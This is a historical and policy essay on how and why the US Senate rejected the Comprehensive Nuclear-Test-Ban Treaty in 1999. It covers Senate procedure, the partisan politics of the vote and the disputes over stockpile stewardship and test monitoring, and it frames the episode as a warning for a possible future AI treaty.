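# The Senate's 1999 Rejection of the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty as a Warning for an AI Treaty

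## The test ban treaty and the Senate's two-thirds rule

On 13 October 1999 the United States Senate voted on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, a 1996 agreement that permanently bans all nuclear explosions. The Congressional Record's *Closing Remarks of Debate and Roll Call Vote* (1999) records 48 votes for and 51 against, with Robert Byrd of West Virginia answering only "present". A treaty needs a two-thirds majority, so the test ban fell 18 or 19 votes short, depending on how Byrd is counted. The United States had led the effort to write the treaty and had been the first country to sign it.

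Some people want the United States to join an AI treaty, a legally binding international agreement limiting the development or use of advanced AI. If such an agreement went to the Senate the way the test ban did, 34 senators could block it.

### What the treaty bans, and who has to join

Each party to the treaty, which is reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), promises not to test nuclear weapons by exploding them, or to cause "any other nuclear explosion". It must also prevent such explosions anywhere under its control and not help or encourage anyone else's. Earlier treaties had only restricted testing. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 drove testing underground, and a 1974 treaty capped underground tests at 150 kilotons. The 1996 negotiators argued over whether to allow very small tests and decided against it, so the treaty bans nuclear explosions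 of any size.

Scheinman, in *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, an overview from about 2003, notes that the treaty does not address the use of nuclear weapons in war and leaves countries free to run computer simulations and non-nuclear experiments on their warheads. The treaty has no end date, but a party can withdraw on six months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its "supreme interests." The United States had at first wanted a right to withdraw after ten years without giving a reason, but it dropped the idea in January 1995 after other countries objected strongly.

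Verification, or how parties check on one another, starts with a worldwide network of 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories. According to Scheinman, 170 of the stations are seismic (50 primary, 120 auxiliary), and their main purpose is to tell an underground nuclear explosion from an earthquake or a mining blast. Another 11 detect sound in the oceans, where it travels so well that few stations are needed, and 60 detect low-frequency sound in the air. The remaining 80 sample the air for radioactive particles. A data centre in Vienna collects the readings and sends a bulletin of events to any member state that wants it. The centre leaves it to governments to judge whether a country has cheated.

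If the readings look suspicious, any party can request an on-site inspection, using the network's data or evidence from the party's own satellites and aircraft, but not from espionage. At least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty organisation's Executive Council must approve the inspection. North America and Western Europe together hold ten of those seats, according to the NPT Briefing Book, so a United States that suspected a secret test would need at least 20 votes from outside its regional group. Inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force, which is when it binds the states that have ratified it, but much of the monitoring network has been running for years.

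The treaty has not entered into force because its negotiators required ratification by 44 named states, rather than by any fixed number of states. All 44 had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. Under this rule, no state has to give up testing for good while a nuclear-capable rival stays free to test, but each of the 44 can veto the treaty. India, which had already said that it could not endorse the draft, objected from the start. It argued that requiring Indian ratification amounted to imposing an obligation on a state without its consent. India then blocked the text at the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva negotiating body, which works by consensus. Australia got around this by taking the text straight to the UN General Assembly, which approved it by 158 votes to 3 with 5 abstentions.

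The Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* counts 188 countries that have signed and 179 that have ratified, but after thirty years the treaty is still not in force. Reaching Critical Will's *The comprehensive nuclear test ban treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs* lists the nine holdouts among the 44. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but have no ratification in place, while India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023 to "mirror" the American position, according to the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for the treaty. Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, found no movement from the United States, Russia or China in August.

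The Senate's vote had effects well beyond the United States, but the Senate was not the only obstacle to the treaty's entry into force. Had it consented in 1999, the treaty would still have needed ratification by China, India, Pakistan and several other countries, and nobody knows how many of them would have followed.

### Signature is not ratification

The president ratifies treaties, although people often say the Senate does. Ratification comes only at the end of a long process, and the signing ceremony comes early in it.

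The executive branch negotiates treaties. The framers may have meant the Senate to advise before a treaty was finished, and George Washington tried this once, going to the chamber in August 1789 to consult senators about planned treaties with Native American nations in the South. Mulligan (2023), in *International Law and Agreements*, relays observers' reports that the experience so frustrated Washington that he vowed never to discuss a treaty there in person again. Presidents soon stopped asking for the Senate's views before finishing a text, and the Supreme Court has since held that only the president has the power to negotiate.

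President Bill Clinton signed the test ban on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature, with the pen John F. Kennedy had used to sign the 1963 treaty. Signing a treaty does not bind a country to the treaty as a whole, but it does oblige the country not to act against the treaty's object or purpose. Setting off a nuclear test would presumably breach that duty, which in the Arms Control Association's view still applies to Russia as a signatory.

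Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in September 1997, a year after signing it. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) describes the steps that follow. The treaty goes to the Committee on Foreign Relations, which can recommend approval, recommend rejection, send it on without a recommendation, or do nothing. The committee has no deadline. An ordinary bill expires when a two-year Congress ends, but a treaty stays with the Senate from one Congress to the next, so a committee can hold it for decades without voting it down.

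If the committee reports the treaty, it can go to the Senate floor. Senators may amend the text there, though they often skip that stage by unanimous consent. They then vote on a "resolution of ratification", a short statement that the Senate advises and consents to ratification. They can attach conditions to the resolution. A reservation, for instance, changes US obligations under the treaty, while an understanding records an interpretation of it. The president can ratify the treaty only by accepting these conditions.

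The Senate can add a condition to a resolution of ratification by simple majority, but the resolution as a whole needs two-thirds. A bare majority that dislikes a treaty can therefore add terms that the president or the other parties will not accept, and a minority of just over a third can defeat the treaty even without added conditions.

The president can ratify a treaty only after the Senate has consented. For a treaty with many parties, ratifying means depositing a formal document with whoever keeps the treaty's records, which for the test ban is the UN Secretary-General. Clinton never reached this step. After the Senate voted the treaty down, it went back to the Foreign Relations Committee, and a later Senate could in principle take it up again.

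This procedure applies to Article II treaties, named for the article of the Constitution that contains the two-thirds rule. The United States can also bind itself in other ways, and the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023) observes that most American commitments now take forms other than the Article II treaty.

### Sixty-seven votes, or sixty-six

A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators voting, so when all 100 vote, 67 must approve it and 34 can block it. Democrats held 45 seats in 1999. Even if all of them voted yes, the test ban treaty needed 22 more votes, which in practice had to come from Republicans. That was about two-fifths of the Republican senators, and their party's leaders opposed the treaty.

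The Constitution requires that "two-thirds of the Senators present concur" in a treaty, so fewer votes are needed when senators are absent. A treaty needs 67 votes when all 100 senators are present and 60 when 90 are. Most accounts simply say that the test ban needed 67. The Washington File's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999), from the US government's news service, equates 67 votes with two-thirds "of the Senate" rather than two-thirds of those present.

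Byrd's case is more awkward because he was in the chamber but did not vote. GPO's *Treaties*, a chapter in the Senate's manual of precedents printed by the Government Publishing Office (GPO), records that Senate Rule XXX repeats the constitutional wording. The presiding officer used the same words that night, announcing that the resolution had not received the votes of two-thirds of the senators "present". Read literally, this means that all 100 senators counted and the treaty needed 67 votes, so answering "present" hurt it as much as voting no. But the Congressional Research Service describes the requirement as two-thirds of those "present and voting", and GPO's *Voting*, another chapter of the manual, states that answering "present" is not a vote. On that reading, 99 senators counted and the treaty needed 66 votes.

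The text supports the literal reading, but practice has sometimes been looser. The Senate once consented to consular conventions with Ireland and the United Kingdom with only two senators on the floor. One said aye and the other did not vote, so only half of those present had concurred. An unchallenged voice vote is weak authority, though, and nobody had a reason to press the point in 1999, because 48 votes fell far short of two-thirds under either reading.

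Whether the two-thirds rule counts only votes cast or everyone present could matter in a close vote. If only votes cast count, the yes votes must be at least double the no votes. The 48 senators who supported the test ban could then have carried it against 24 opponents, so 27 of the 51 would have had to sit out. If everyone present counts, staying in the chamber without voting does not help. A senator who wants to let a treaty through without voting for it would do better to leave the room, because that works on either reading.

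### The Senate's record before 1999

The Council on Foreign Relations counts the test ban among only 22 treaties ever defeated in a Senate floor vote. In October 1999, its defeat was widely compared to that of another, the Treaty of Versailles, which ended the First World War with Germany and created the League of Nations. Dannheisser (1999), in *Senate Rejection of Treaty Leaves Much Unresolved*, reported the comparison the day after the vote.

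The Treaty of Versailles shows how the two voting rules work against each other. A majority of senators had attached reservations to the treaty. President Woodrow Wilson would not accept them and urged Democrats to vote against the treaty in that form. In November 1919 the Senate rejected it both with and without the reservations. In March 1920 senators voted 49 to 35 for the treaty with reservations, which was seven votes short of two-thirds. The Senate then sent the treaty back to the president, and the United States never joined the League of Nations.

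According to Bunn and Rhinelander (1999), in *Senate CTBT Rejection Not The End*, the Senate did not reject another treaty on international security for the next 79 years. Both were lawyers who had worked on American arms control delegations and wanted the test ban approved. They wrote that treaties without enough votes were usually delayed rather than rejected, so they did not take the long gap as evidence of a friendly Senate. The Senate did not approve the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits gas and germ warfare, until the mid-1970s. President Lyndon Johnson did not push for a vote on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, while Richard Nixon was campaigning against it. After taking office, Nixon changed his position and won the Senate's approval. Even the 1963 test ban lacked two-thirds support in a Senate that Democrats controlled, until the Republican leader, Everett Dirksen,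 endorsed it two days before the vote.

Bunn and Rhinelander said they knew of no important security treaty from a Democratic administration since the 1940s, other than the 1963 treaty, that had won the Senate's consent. This is an overstatement, since in 1998 the Senate voted 80 to 19 for the protocols the Clinton administration had negotiated to bring Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic into NATO. Still, the partisan pattern was strong enough that in 1997 Bunn and Rhinelander predicted the test ban was unlikely to pass before the 2000 election.

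The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the production and possession of chemical weapons, is the best evidence that a Democratic president could meet the two-thirds rule in a Republican Senate. The Senate approved it in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26. Republicans held 55 seats then and again after the 1998 elections, so the test ban faced the same party split. All 45 Democrats voted for the convention, and 29 Republicans joined them, seven more than it needed.

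To win those votes, Clinton's officials negotiated nearly 30 conditions with a group of Republican senators picked by the majority leader, Trent Lott. The conditions dealt with how the United States would interpret and administer the convention. Bob Dole, who had run against Clinton for president months before, spoke in favor of the convention at a White House ceremony that members of George H. W. Bush's administration attended.

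The convention had an advantage that bargaining could not have given the test ban. The Reagan and Bush administrations had negotiated it and Bush had signed it. Many people called it the "Bush Treaty", and a Republican could vote for it without giving Clinton a victory on a treaty of his own. It is hard to say how much of the 1997 result came from this and how much from the conditions, since the convention had both. When the Senate voted on the test ban thirty months later, four Republicans supported it.

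## How the treaty was blocked, scheduled and defeated, 1997 to 1999

### Two years in committee

Clinton sent the test ban treaty to the Senate on 22 September 1997, according to Congressional Digest's *Senate Consideration of the CTBT* (1999), though *How The US Senate Rejected CTBT Ratification* (Kimball, 1999) gives the date as 23 September. Daryl Kimball ran the Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, an alliance of 17 arms control organisations that lobbied for the treaty. His chronology is detailed, but he treats the opponents' arguments as errors, so it helps to read it alongside the opponents' own statements to the Senate.

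The treaty went to the Foreign Relations Committee, chaired by Jesse Helms, a Republican from North Carolina. In January 1998 Helms wrote to Clinton that he would hold no hearings on it until the administration sent him two other agreements, neither of which dealt with nuclear testing: a set of 1997 amendments to the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited American and Russian missile defenses, and the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. Helms defended the demand in the Congressional Record for 30 September 1999. He told the Senate that Clinton had promised in writing to send him the ABM agreement, and that he himself was not willing to leave Americans "naked" against a missile attack.

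Clinton could not easily give Helms what he wanted. The administration planned to send the ABM amendments only after Russia had ratified START II, a treaty cutting long-range nuclear weapons, and the Russian parliament did not ratify it. The Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong*, a later analysis that Kimball also wrote, describes a White House busy with the 1998 elections, the expansion of NATO, Clinton's impeachment and then the war over Kosovo. Clinton had appointed an official to run the NATO campaign in the Senate but never appointed one for the test ban, even though treaty supporters had been asking him to since May 1997.

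### Kyl counts votes while Dorgan demands one

As long as Helms held the treaty, most people on either side saw little point in preparing for a vote, but Jon Kyl, a Republican from Arizona, prepared anyway. Dunlop and du Preez's *The United States and the CTBT* dates his first meetings of Senate staff to February 1999. That spring Kyl and a few colleagues began sounding out other Republicans, avoiding anyone who might tell others. Their staff put together briefing books and arranged meetings with former defense secretaries and weapons scientists. James Schlesinger, secretary of defense and then of energy in the 1970s, briefed Republican senators. Trent Lott, the majority leader, later said Schlesinger's presentation had "cemented" his own opposition.

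Kyl said that by 14 September he had 34 senators against the treaty, enough to block it. By the end of the month he had 42. The earlier meetings suggest that Kyl had been planning for months, although Kimball wrote in his 1999 account that the opponents began lobbying in earnest only in September. Kimball's dating makes the campaign look like a reaction to Democratic pressure.

The treaty's supporters also counted votes, but their count was badly wrong. Kimball reports that in September they saw 20 to 25 senators as undecided and thought they needed to win over about 15. But if Kyl had pledges from 42 of the 55 Republicans, only 13 were left to win over. If all 13 had joined the 45 Democrats, the treaty would have had 58 votes.

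Byron Dorgan, a Democrat from North Dakota, knew nothing of this. He wanted the Senate to act before a conference on the treaty opened in Vienna on 6 October. On 20 July nine senators from both parties held a press conference to demand action, and all 45 Democrats signed a letter asking for hearings and a vote. (Kimball names Lott as the letter's recipient in his text but Helms in a footnote, and Helms also says it went to him.) Helms suggested in reply that Dorgan write to the president and ask for the ABM amendments and the Kyoto Protocol.

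On 8 September Dorgan threatened to hold up the Senate's other business. Lott warned him two days later that if senators called up the treaty without proper consideration, "it could be defeated". On 22 September Sandy Berger, Clinton's national security adviser, met the Democratic leaders to plan their next step. They settled on a non-binding resolution asking for hearings and for a vote by 31 March 2000. They discussed the risk that Lott would respond by calling a vote at short notice, but thought it was low.

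### Lott's offer

Lott called a vote at short notice. Accounts date his offer of a vote to either 29 or 30 September because, as Helms later explained, Lott showed the Democrats a draft on Wednesday the 29th and made the offer on the Senate floor the next day.

Lott's first terms, recorded in the Congressional Record for 30 September, were that debate would open on 6 October and last ten hours, followed by a vote. Each party's leader could offer one amendment to the resolution of ratification, and nobody could propose any other condition or reservation. Lott needed unanimous consent, so any one senator could block the terms. Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader, refused, objecting that ten hours was too little, that 6 October was too soon, and that the draft already provided for returning the treaty to the president, as if the Senate had voted it down.

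The two leaders reached a deal the next day, Friday 1 October. Debate would begin on 8 October, with a vote as early as 12 October. The agreement allowed 14 hours of debate on the treaty and four more on each of two amendments. Accounts of the total differ because Lott's figure of 18 hours includes only one amendment, while Helms's figure of 22 includes both.

The limit on amendments probably did more damage than the limit on hours of debate. Negotiated conditions had helped win Republican votes for the Chemical Weapons Convention. This time the Democrats had only one amendment, and they used it for six "safeguards" that Clinton had announced in 1995, including a readiness to withdraw from the treaty if the country ever needed to test again. That left them no amendment for negotiated conditions that might have won Republican votes.

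Lott could have left the treaty in Helms's committee for as long as Republicans controlled the Senate. Democrats later concluded that he offered a vote because he saw a chance to humiliate Clinton. Republicans described the offer as defensive, saying they expected the White House to campaign publicly for a popular treaty and wanted to defeat it before the pressure built. The offer made sense under either explanation because Lott already had 42 pledges to vote against the treaty.

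The Democrats accepted Lott's offer although they suspected that he had the votes to defeat the treaty, since he was unlikely to have released it otherwise. They had demanded a vote for two years, and Lott used that to press them when they hesitated. "Do they want it or not?" he asked in the Congressional Record for 1 October. If they refused, the treaty would probably sit in committee until at least the middle of 2001. Joseph Biden, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, argued that if the treaty was going to die, it was better to "go at least with the world knowing who killed you". He also wanted every senator on record before the 2000 elections.

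Some Democrats were more hopeful. They did not know about Kyl's pledges, and they thought Republicans might back down rather than defeat a popular treaty. Lott had been flexible over the Chemical Weapons Convention, so they thought he might relax the terms. They also thought that even a losing vote would probably produce a majority for the treaty and give them an issue to campaign on. Several senators were tired of waiting for Clinton and hoped a deadline would force him to act.

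White House staff disagreed and told Daschle and Biden to reject the deal, because they believed that winning enough Republicans would take long, quiet negotiation, which two weeks did not allow. The Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium* reports that the Democrats agreed "in consultation with the White House", and Helms also said that they had consulted it. These accounts can all be true, because the senators could have asked for advice and then ignored it. Daschle accepted reluctantly. According to the Congressional Record for that day, he called the procedure unfair and even dangerous but thought it might be the best he could get.

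### The failed retreat

Clinton now campaigned hard, but within four days the treaty's supporters could see they would lose. At a White House dinner on Tuesday 5 October, senators from both parties told him so. Pete Domenici, a Republican who would vote against the treaty, urged him to shelve it because an outright rejection would have consequences abroad. From then on the administration promoted the treaty while trying to stop the vote.

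Lott would agree to a delay only if Clinton asked for it in writing and promised that the treaty would not come back while he was president. A White House spokesman quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Willing to Delay Vote on Test Ban Treaty* dismissed the idea of a promise and said he knew of no plan to send a letter. On 11 October Clinton wrote to both leaders asking them to postpone the vote, but he would not make the promise. Berger explained that the president did not want to announce to the world that the United States was out of the non-proliferation business for an election year. Kimball adds that such a promise might have weakened the country's legal obligations as a signatory.

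The next day John Warner, the Republican chairman of the Armed Services Committee, and Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democrat from New York, sent the leaders a letter signed by 62 senators, 24 Republicans and 38 Democrats. The signers asked them to put off the final vote until the next Congress, which would begin in January 2001 (Warner, Lugar and colleagues, 1999, *Letter signed by 62 Senators requesting a delay on consideration*). Warner and Richard Lugar wrote that they would vote against the treaty if it came up that day, and Moynihan and Biden wrote that they would vote for it, but all four wanted to wait.

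More than three-fifths of the Senate wanted a delay, but the Senate had set the schedule by unanimous consent and could change it only the same way. James Inhofe, a Republican from Oklahoma, stayed in the chamber throughout the debate so that he could object to any attempt to change it.

Daschle and Lott came close to a deal anyway. Daschle offered his own promise, in place of Clinton's, not to seek a vote before 2001 unless both leaders agreed that extraordinary circumstances required one. Democrats believed that Lott had shaken hands on it. Then Helms, Kyl, Inhofe, Paul Coverdell of Georgia and Bob Smith of New Hampshire went to Lott's office and told him they would block the deal.

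They had several reasons to oppose a postponement. A promise from Daschle would not stop Clinton or other Democrats from demanding a vote whenever something happened abroad. On the day of Daschle's letter, Pakistan's army overthrew the elected government, and Daschle told the Senate that this might be the kind of event he had in mind. Helms also argued, in the Congressional Record for 13 October, that because the United States had signed the treaty, international law would bind it to the treaty's terms unless the Senate explicitly rejected the treaty. Daschle had already disputed that reasoning earlier in the day's debate, saying that a vote against the treaty would change nothing because only the president could end a signatory's obligations. Smith's argument was more openly political. He said that a postponement would let the White House claim it had saved the treaty, and that "there is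 no conservative victory in that".

The Senate could still have avoided voting on the treaty. It had interrupted the treaty debate to pass a farm spending bill, and Lott's motion to resume the debate needed a simple majority. He admitted on the floor that the interruption had probably been a mistake. If five Republicans had voted with the 45 Democrats, the motion would have failed on a tie, and the treaty would have stayed on the Senate's calendar without a vote. The day before, 24 Republicans had asked in writing for a delay.

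The motion passed 55 to 45 on the afternoon of 13 October. Every Republican voted for it, including the four who would vote for the treaty that evening. Lott had not released his members to vote as they liked, and they treated the motion as a test of whether he controlled the Senate. Warner said later that nobody should put Republicans in a position where they had to challenge their leader.

Robert Byrd, who had led the Senate's Democrats for 12 years, had asked to speak for 15 minutes before that vote, and Lott had refused. Byrd then complained about the refusal at length during the treaty debate and pointed out that it had saved Lott no time.

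### The final vote

According to the Arms Control Association, the 48 votes for the treaty came from 44 Democrats and four Republicans: John Chafee of Rhode Island, James Jeffords of Vermont, Gordon Smith of Oregon and Arlen Specter of Pennsylvania. The 51 votes against came from 50 Republicans and Bob Smith, then an independent, though most counts include him among the 55 Republicans. Byrd, the remaining Democrat, answered "present". He complained that the Senate had effectively abdicated its duty to advise and consent.

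All four Republicans who voted yes had signed the Warner-Moynihan letter. The other 20 Republican signers had wanted to avoid a vote, but when Lott forced one, they voted no with their party.

### A popular treaty

Most Americans who had an opinion wanted the treaty. In a national poll in June 1999, 82% of respondents favored Senate approval, including 80% of Republicans. A July poll in North Carolina, Helms's own state, found 75% support, and Democratic senators assumed that 70 to 80% of the public agreed with them. Kimball's coalition publicized the national figures, so they deserve some caution, but Republican leaders did not dispute the treaty's popularity.

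The treaty's opponents thought that public support for it was shallow, so they planned a quick vote that would leave the public little time to notice. The Republicans who cared about the treaty were mostly party activists, who supplied much of the party's money and organisation. Conservative politicians and broadcasters had told them that the treaty threatened American security and sovereignty. A Republican senator therefore had more to fear from enraging the activists, on whom he most depended, than from slightly annoying the many people who favoured the treaty.

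A poll taken just after the vote gives the Republican leaders some support. Only 47% of respondents called the rejection a bad thing, while 26% called it good and the rest said neither or did not know. The 47% can't be compared directly with the 82% in June, because the questions differed, but it does not suggest widespread public anger. The day after the vote, Al Gore made the treaty the subject of his first television advertisement of the presidential campaign, but other issues decided the 2000 election.

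### Why the treaty lost

Kimball puts much of the blame on partisan hatred. He suggests that the vote may have had more to do with the Monica Lewinsky scandal, which had led to Clinton's impeachment, than with nuclear testing. That is a guess about motives, but there is evidence that partisan pressure played some part. One Republican aide recalled that the party's base wanted to see senators "spiking the ball on something that belonged to Bill Clinton". Lott had faced a conservative backlash after voting for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and had made it clear to Democrats that he would never expose himself to that again.

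Many senators blamed the schedule. Lugar complained that the Senate had squeezed a process of many months into a few days, and that many of his colleagues knew little about the treaty. Helms replied that Republicans had scheduled more debate than for any other recent arms control treaty. He and Daschle both put figures into the Congressional Record on the day of the vote, and they measured different things:

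| Treaty | Days of Foreign Relations hearings (Daschle) | Hours of floor debate (Helms) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional Forces in Europe, 1991 | 5 | 6 |
| START I, 1992 | 19 | 9.5 |
| START II, 1996 | 8 | 6 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | 14 | 18 |
| Test ban, 1999 | 1 | 22 (scheduled) |

Helms was right that the floor debate would be long by recent standards. Lott expected the actual debate to take 15 or 16 hours. But Daschle was right that the committee had held almost no hearings on the test ban, and hearings are where senators question experts and find out what they would need in order to vote yes. Helms claimed that the treaty had come up in 14 of his committee's hearings, but the hearings he listed were on subjects such as India, China, Iraq and missile defense, and none had the test ban in its title.

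Kyl had his 34 votes against the treaty two weeks before Lott offered a date, so the rushed schedule did not create the opposition. Clinton complained, perhaps fairly, that many Republicans had committed themselves before they heard a single witness, but this also means that the short debate was not why he lost their votes. The schedule did remove any chance of winning them back with hearings and negotiated conditions.

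The White House could have started that work much earlier. Clinton mentioned the treaty in two State of the Union addresses and secured the support of four former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but he ran no sustained campaign in the Senate until the vote was days away. His aides had held back partly on purpose, fearing that a loud presidential campaign would turn the treaty into a party fight and drive off the Republicans they needed. Lott said the White House discovered that it lacked the votes because "we had been doing our work". Dunlop and du Preez judge that nothing Clinton did in October could have changed the result, and Kyl's count supports that judgment. Even Kimball concedes that nobody will ever know whether a campaign begun in 1997 would have worked.

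Lott denied that politics had played a part, telling reporters the next day that the vote "was about the substance of the treaty, and that's all it was". This is hard to believe as an account of how the vote came about, since sixty-two senators had asked not to hold it and party discipline brought it on anyway. It is more plausible as an explanation of why the treaty fell so far short. Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, had publicly asked for a postponement, so he was evidently not trying to embarrass Clinton. When the effort to postpone the vote failed, he wrote to Helms that he could not recommend a vote for the treaty, citing doubts about verification, the aging of American warheads and the ban's unlimited duration. Lugar also wanted a delay and also opposed the treaty. *Republicans Want Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1999), a US government report from International Information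 Programs, states that many Republicans who voted no said afterwards that the country should go on refraining from nuclear tests and that the Senate could still approve a test ban in the future.

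## Whether the objections held up, and whether the defeat was typical

### The case against a permanent ban

Party tactics decided when the Senate voted, but the treaty's opponents also had a serious case, starting with the problem of aging warheads. Nuclear weapons contain explosives, plastics and radioactive metals that change over the years, and until 1992 American scientists could settle doubts about a design by setting one off. Cohen, in *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, writes that many opponents cited a 1987 report from Lawrence Livermore, one of the three US nuclear weapons laboratories. According to the report, a third of the designs introduced since 1958 had needed further tests to correct flaws.

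Stockpile stewardship, which was supposed to replace test explosions with simulations and non-nuclear experiments, was only a few years old. James Schlesinger told the Armed Services Committee that the programme would not be fully running for another ten years, and that confidence in the warheads would inevitably decline without tests. He particularly disliked that the ban was permanent.

Opponents also doubted that anyone could enforce the ban. Small explosions might escape detection, and the treaty does not define a "nuclear explosion". The United States took the ban to mean "zero yield", so even a tiny self-sustaining chain reaction would break it. *Correcting the Most Serious Mistake* (Faust and Kvartalnov, 2022) recounts Jon Kyl's warning that other countries might read the ban more loosely.

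Together these points formed an argument that the treaty was unfair. *Senate Republicans' Finest Hour* (Kagan, 1999) quotes at length Richard Perle, a former Reagan administration official, who compared the treaty to an agreement in which police and criminals accept the same restrictions. The United States would comply and grow less sure of its weapons, while at least one rogue state would almost certainly cheat. Kyl added that allies who lost faith in American warheads might build their own, so the ban could spread nuclear weapons.

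Supporters conceded that neither stewardship nor monitoring was perfect, but argued that the United States could bear the risk better than anyone else. John Kerry, a Democrat from Massachusetts, pointed out that the United States had carried out over 1,000 tests, more than any other country, so a worldwide halt would preserve its lead. Clinton's defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff testified that tests too small to detect were also too small to matter militarily. Under Clinton's safeguards, the president could withdraw from the treaty if a crucial warhead developed a fault that only a test could resolve.

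Perle's comparison also left out the fact that, without a treaty, the "criminals" could test openly and break no promise. Even a ban that some countries might evade could restrain them more than no ban.

### What the laboratory directors said

The directors of the three weapons laboratories testified on 7 October 1999, and both sides quoted them. Bruce Tarter of Livermore called stewardship "an excellent bet, but ... not a sure thing". Paul Robinson of Sandia warned that the United States would be at "an intolerable disadvantage" if it kept strictly to zero yield while others tested up to the limit of detection. Treaty opponents used this testimony on the Senate floor the next day.

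But when Carl Levin, a Democrat from Michigan, pressed the directors, they said they supported the treaty, provided stewardship had full funding and the Senate adopted the six safeguards. According to the Arms Control Association, they issued a joint statement the next day to clarify their views. They wrote that there could never be a guarantee, but that they were "confident that a fully supported and sustained stockpile stewardship program" would maintain the deterrent without tests.

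The directors had issued a similar statement in February 1998, without the doubts. Some supporters wondered whether the directors raised them later because they saw that the treaty was going to lose and that its opponents controlled Congress. That is possible, but the testimony is also consistent with their earlier view, because a scientist can be confident in a programme and still refuse to guarantee it forever. Robinson's warning is harder to reconcile with the joint statement, because he was worried about what other countries might learn from secret tests, which confidence in American warheads does not address.

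Terry Deibel, who wrote a Georgetown University case study of the vote, argued that because the treaty banned every test forever, a senator had to be nearly certain about stewardship, monitoring, and even the future of war to vote for it. He thought Clinton should have lowered the stakes by seeking a less complete ban of limited duration.

Deibel admitted that this would have been difficult. Other countries had fiercely opposed the ten-year exit and the American proposals to allow some small tests and make inspections easier to request, all of which would have appealed to moderate Republicans. A partial ban would probably have been harder to negotiate and would have done less to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

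After the defeat, Clinton asked John Shalikashvili, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to consult senators. In January 2001 Shalikashvili proposed a way to soften the treaty's permanence without reopening its text. The Senate and the executive branch would review the treaty together every ten years, and the president would be prepared to withdraw if grave doubts remained. Permanence also did not stop later presidents from leaving other treaties. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. Neither had an end date, and both had withdrawal clauses much like the test ban's.

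### The warheads since 1999

Tarter's excellent bet has succeeded so far. The laboratory directors and the commander of US nuclear forces assess the warheads every year, and *The logic for US ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Pifer, 2024) reports that no assessment has found a technical reason to resume testing. Senior laboratory officials told Pifer, a former diplomat who favors the treaty, that stewardship equipment had helped them understand parts of a nuclear explosion that they had not understood from tests. The laboratories have extended the lives of old warheads and are developing a new one, the W93, from designs and parts that earlier tests covered.

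The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, twice convened experts to examine the treaty's technical problems. In 2002 the first committee concluded that the country could maintain its existing weapons without tests if it paid for the necessary work. In 2012 the second found that the tools for this work were better than the first had expected.

These findings deserve some caution because the directors who vouch for the warheads also run the laboratories that maintain them, and nobody has exploded an old warhead to check that it still works. Three decades of success also can't prove that stewardship will work indefinitely. Spring (2011), in *U.S. Should Reject Ratification of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued that the weapons complex had grown weaker since 1999 and that new investment might not repair it. But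 that is mainly a reason to fund the laboratories, and the directors had already made such funding a condition of their support.

The objection also looks weaker because the United States conducted no nuclear tests after the vote, so ratification would not have prevented any. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, said that a senator "might have been right" to oppose the treaty in 1999 and right to support it later, because things had changed.

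### Better monitoring, with a gap at the bottom

When the Senate voted, the treaty's organisation had not certified any monitoring stations. Cohen reports that the network had more than 300 facilities by 2021. It detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. Twenty seismic stations picked up the first, in 2006, although the network was unfinished and some estimates put the explosion at the equivalent of only about 1,000 tons of TNT. A hundred stations detected the largest, in 2017.

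The CTBTO (2026), which runs the network, puts the network's detection threshold at about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb. At a known test site, where analysts can compare a new signal with records of old explosions, the network may detect a blast of only a few tonnes. But Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation, said in April 2026 that it was "way less confident" below 500 tonnes, Rudaw reported.

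Whether that gap matters depends on what a country could learn from tests within it. The 2012 committee saw no significant advantage in tests below one ton, which monitors could easily miss. According to Liang's summary in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (2026), the committee found that larger tests of under 100 tons could help a country check the safety of its weapons or develop simple low-yield bombs. Tests between 100 tons and a kiloton could let it improve its designs and prove that compact warheads work. Some tests below the network's general threshold could therefore be militarily useful, so the administration's witnesses were too dismissive in 1999.

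A country can also muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a method called decoupling. In a salt dome, this once cut the apparent yield by a factor of 70. The 2002 committee expected a factor of 20 to 40 in rock, which would make a 400-ton explosion look like one of 10 to 20 tons. But a country can't be sure beforehand how well the cavity will work, and the committee judged that none could confidently hide an underground explosion larger than one or two kilotons.

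Each side was partly right about verification. The monitoring network can now detect the kind of testing that North Korea needed to build its arsenal, but the treaty bans explosions of any size, and nobody can verify a ban that complete.

### Did others cheat?

The United States has for years accused Russia of conducting very small nuclear tests. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's top arms control official, also accused China of setting off a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and using decoupling to conceal it. TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* points out that the State Department's April 2025 compliance report had not mentioned such Chinese tests. China called the accusation groundless.

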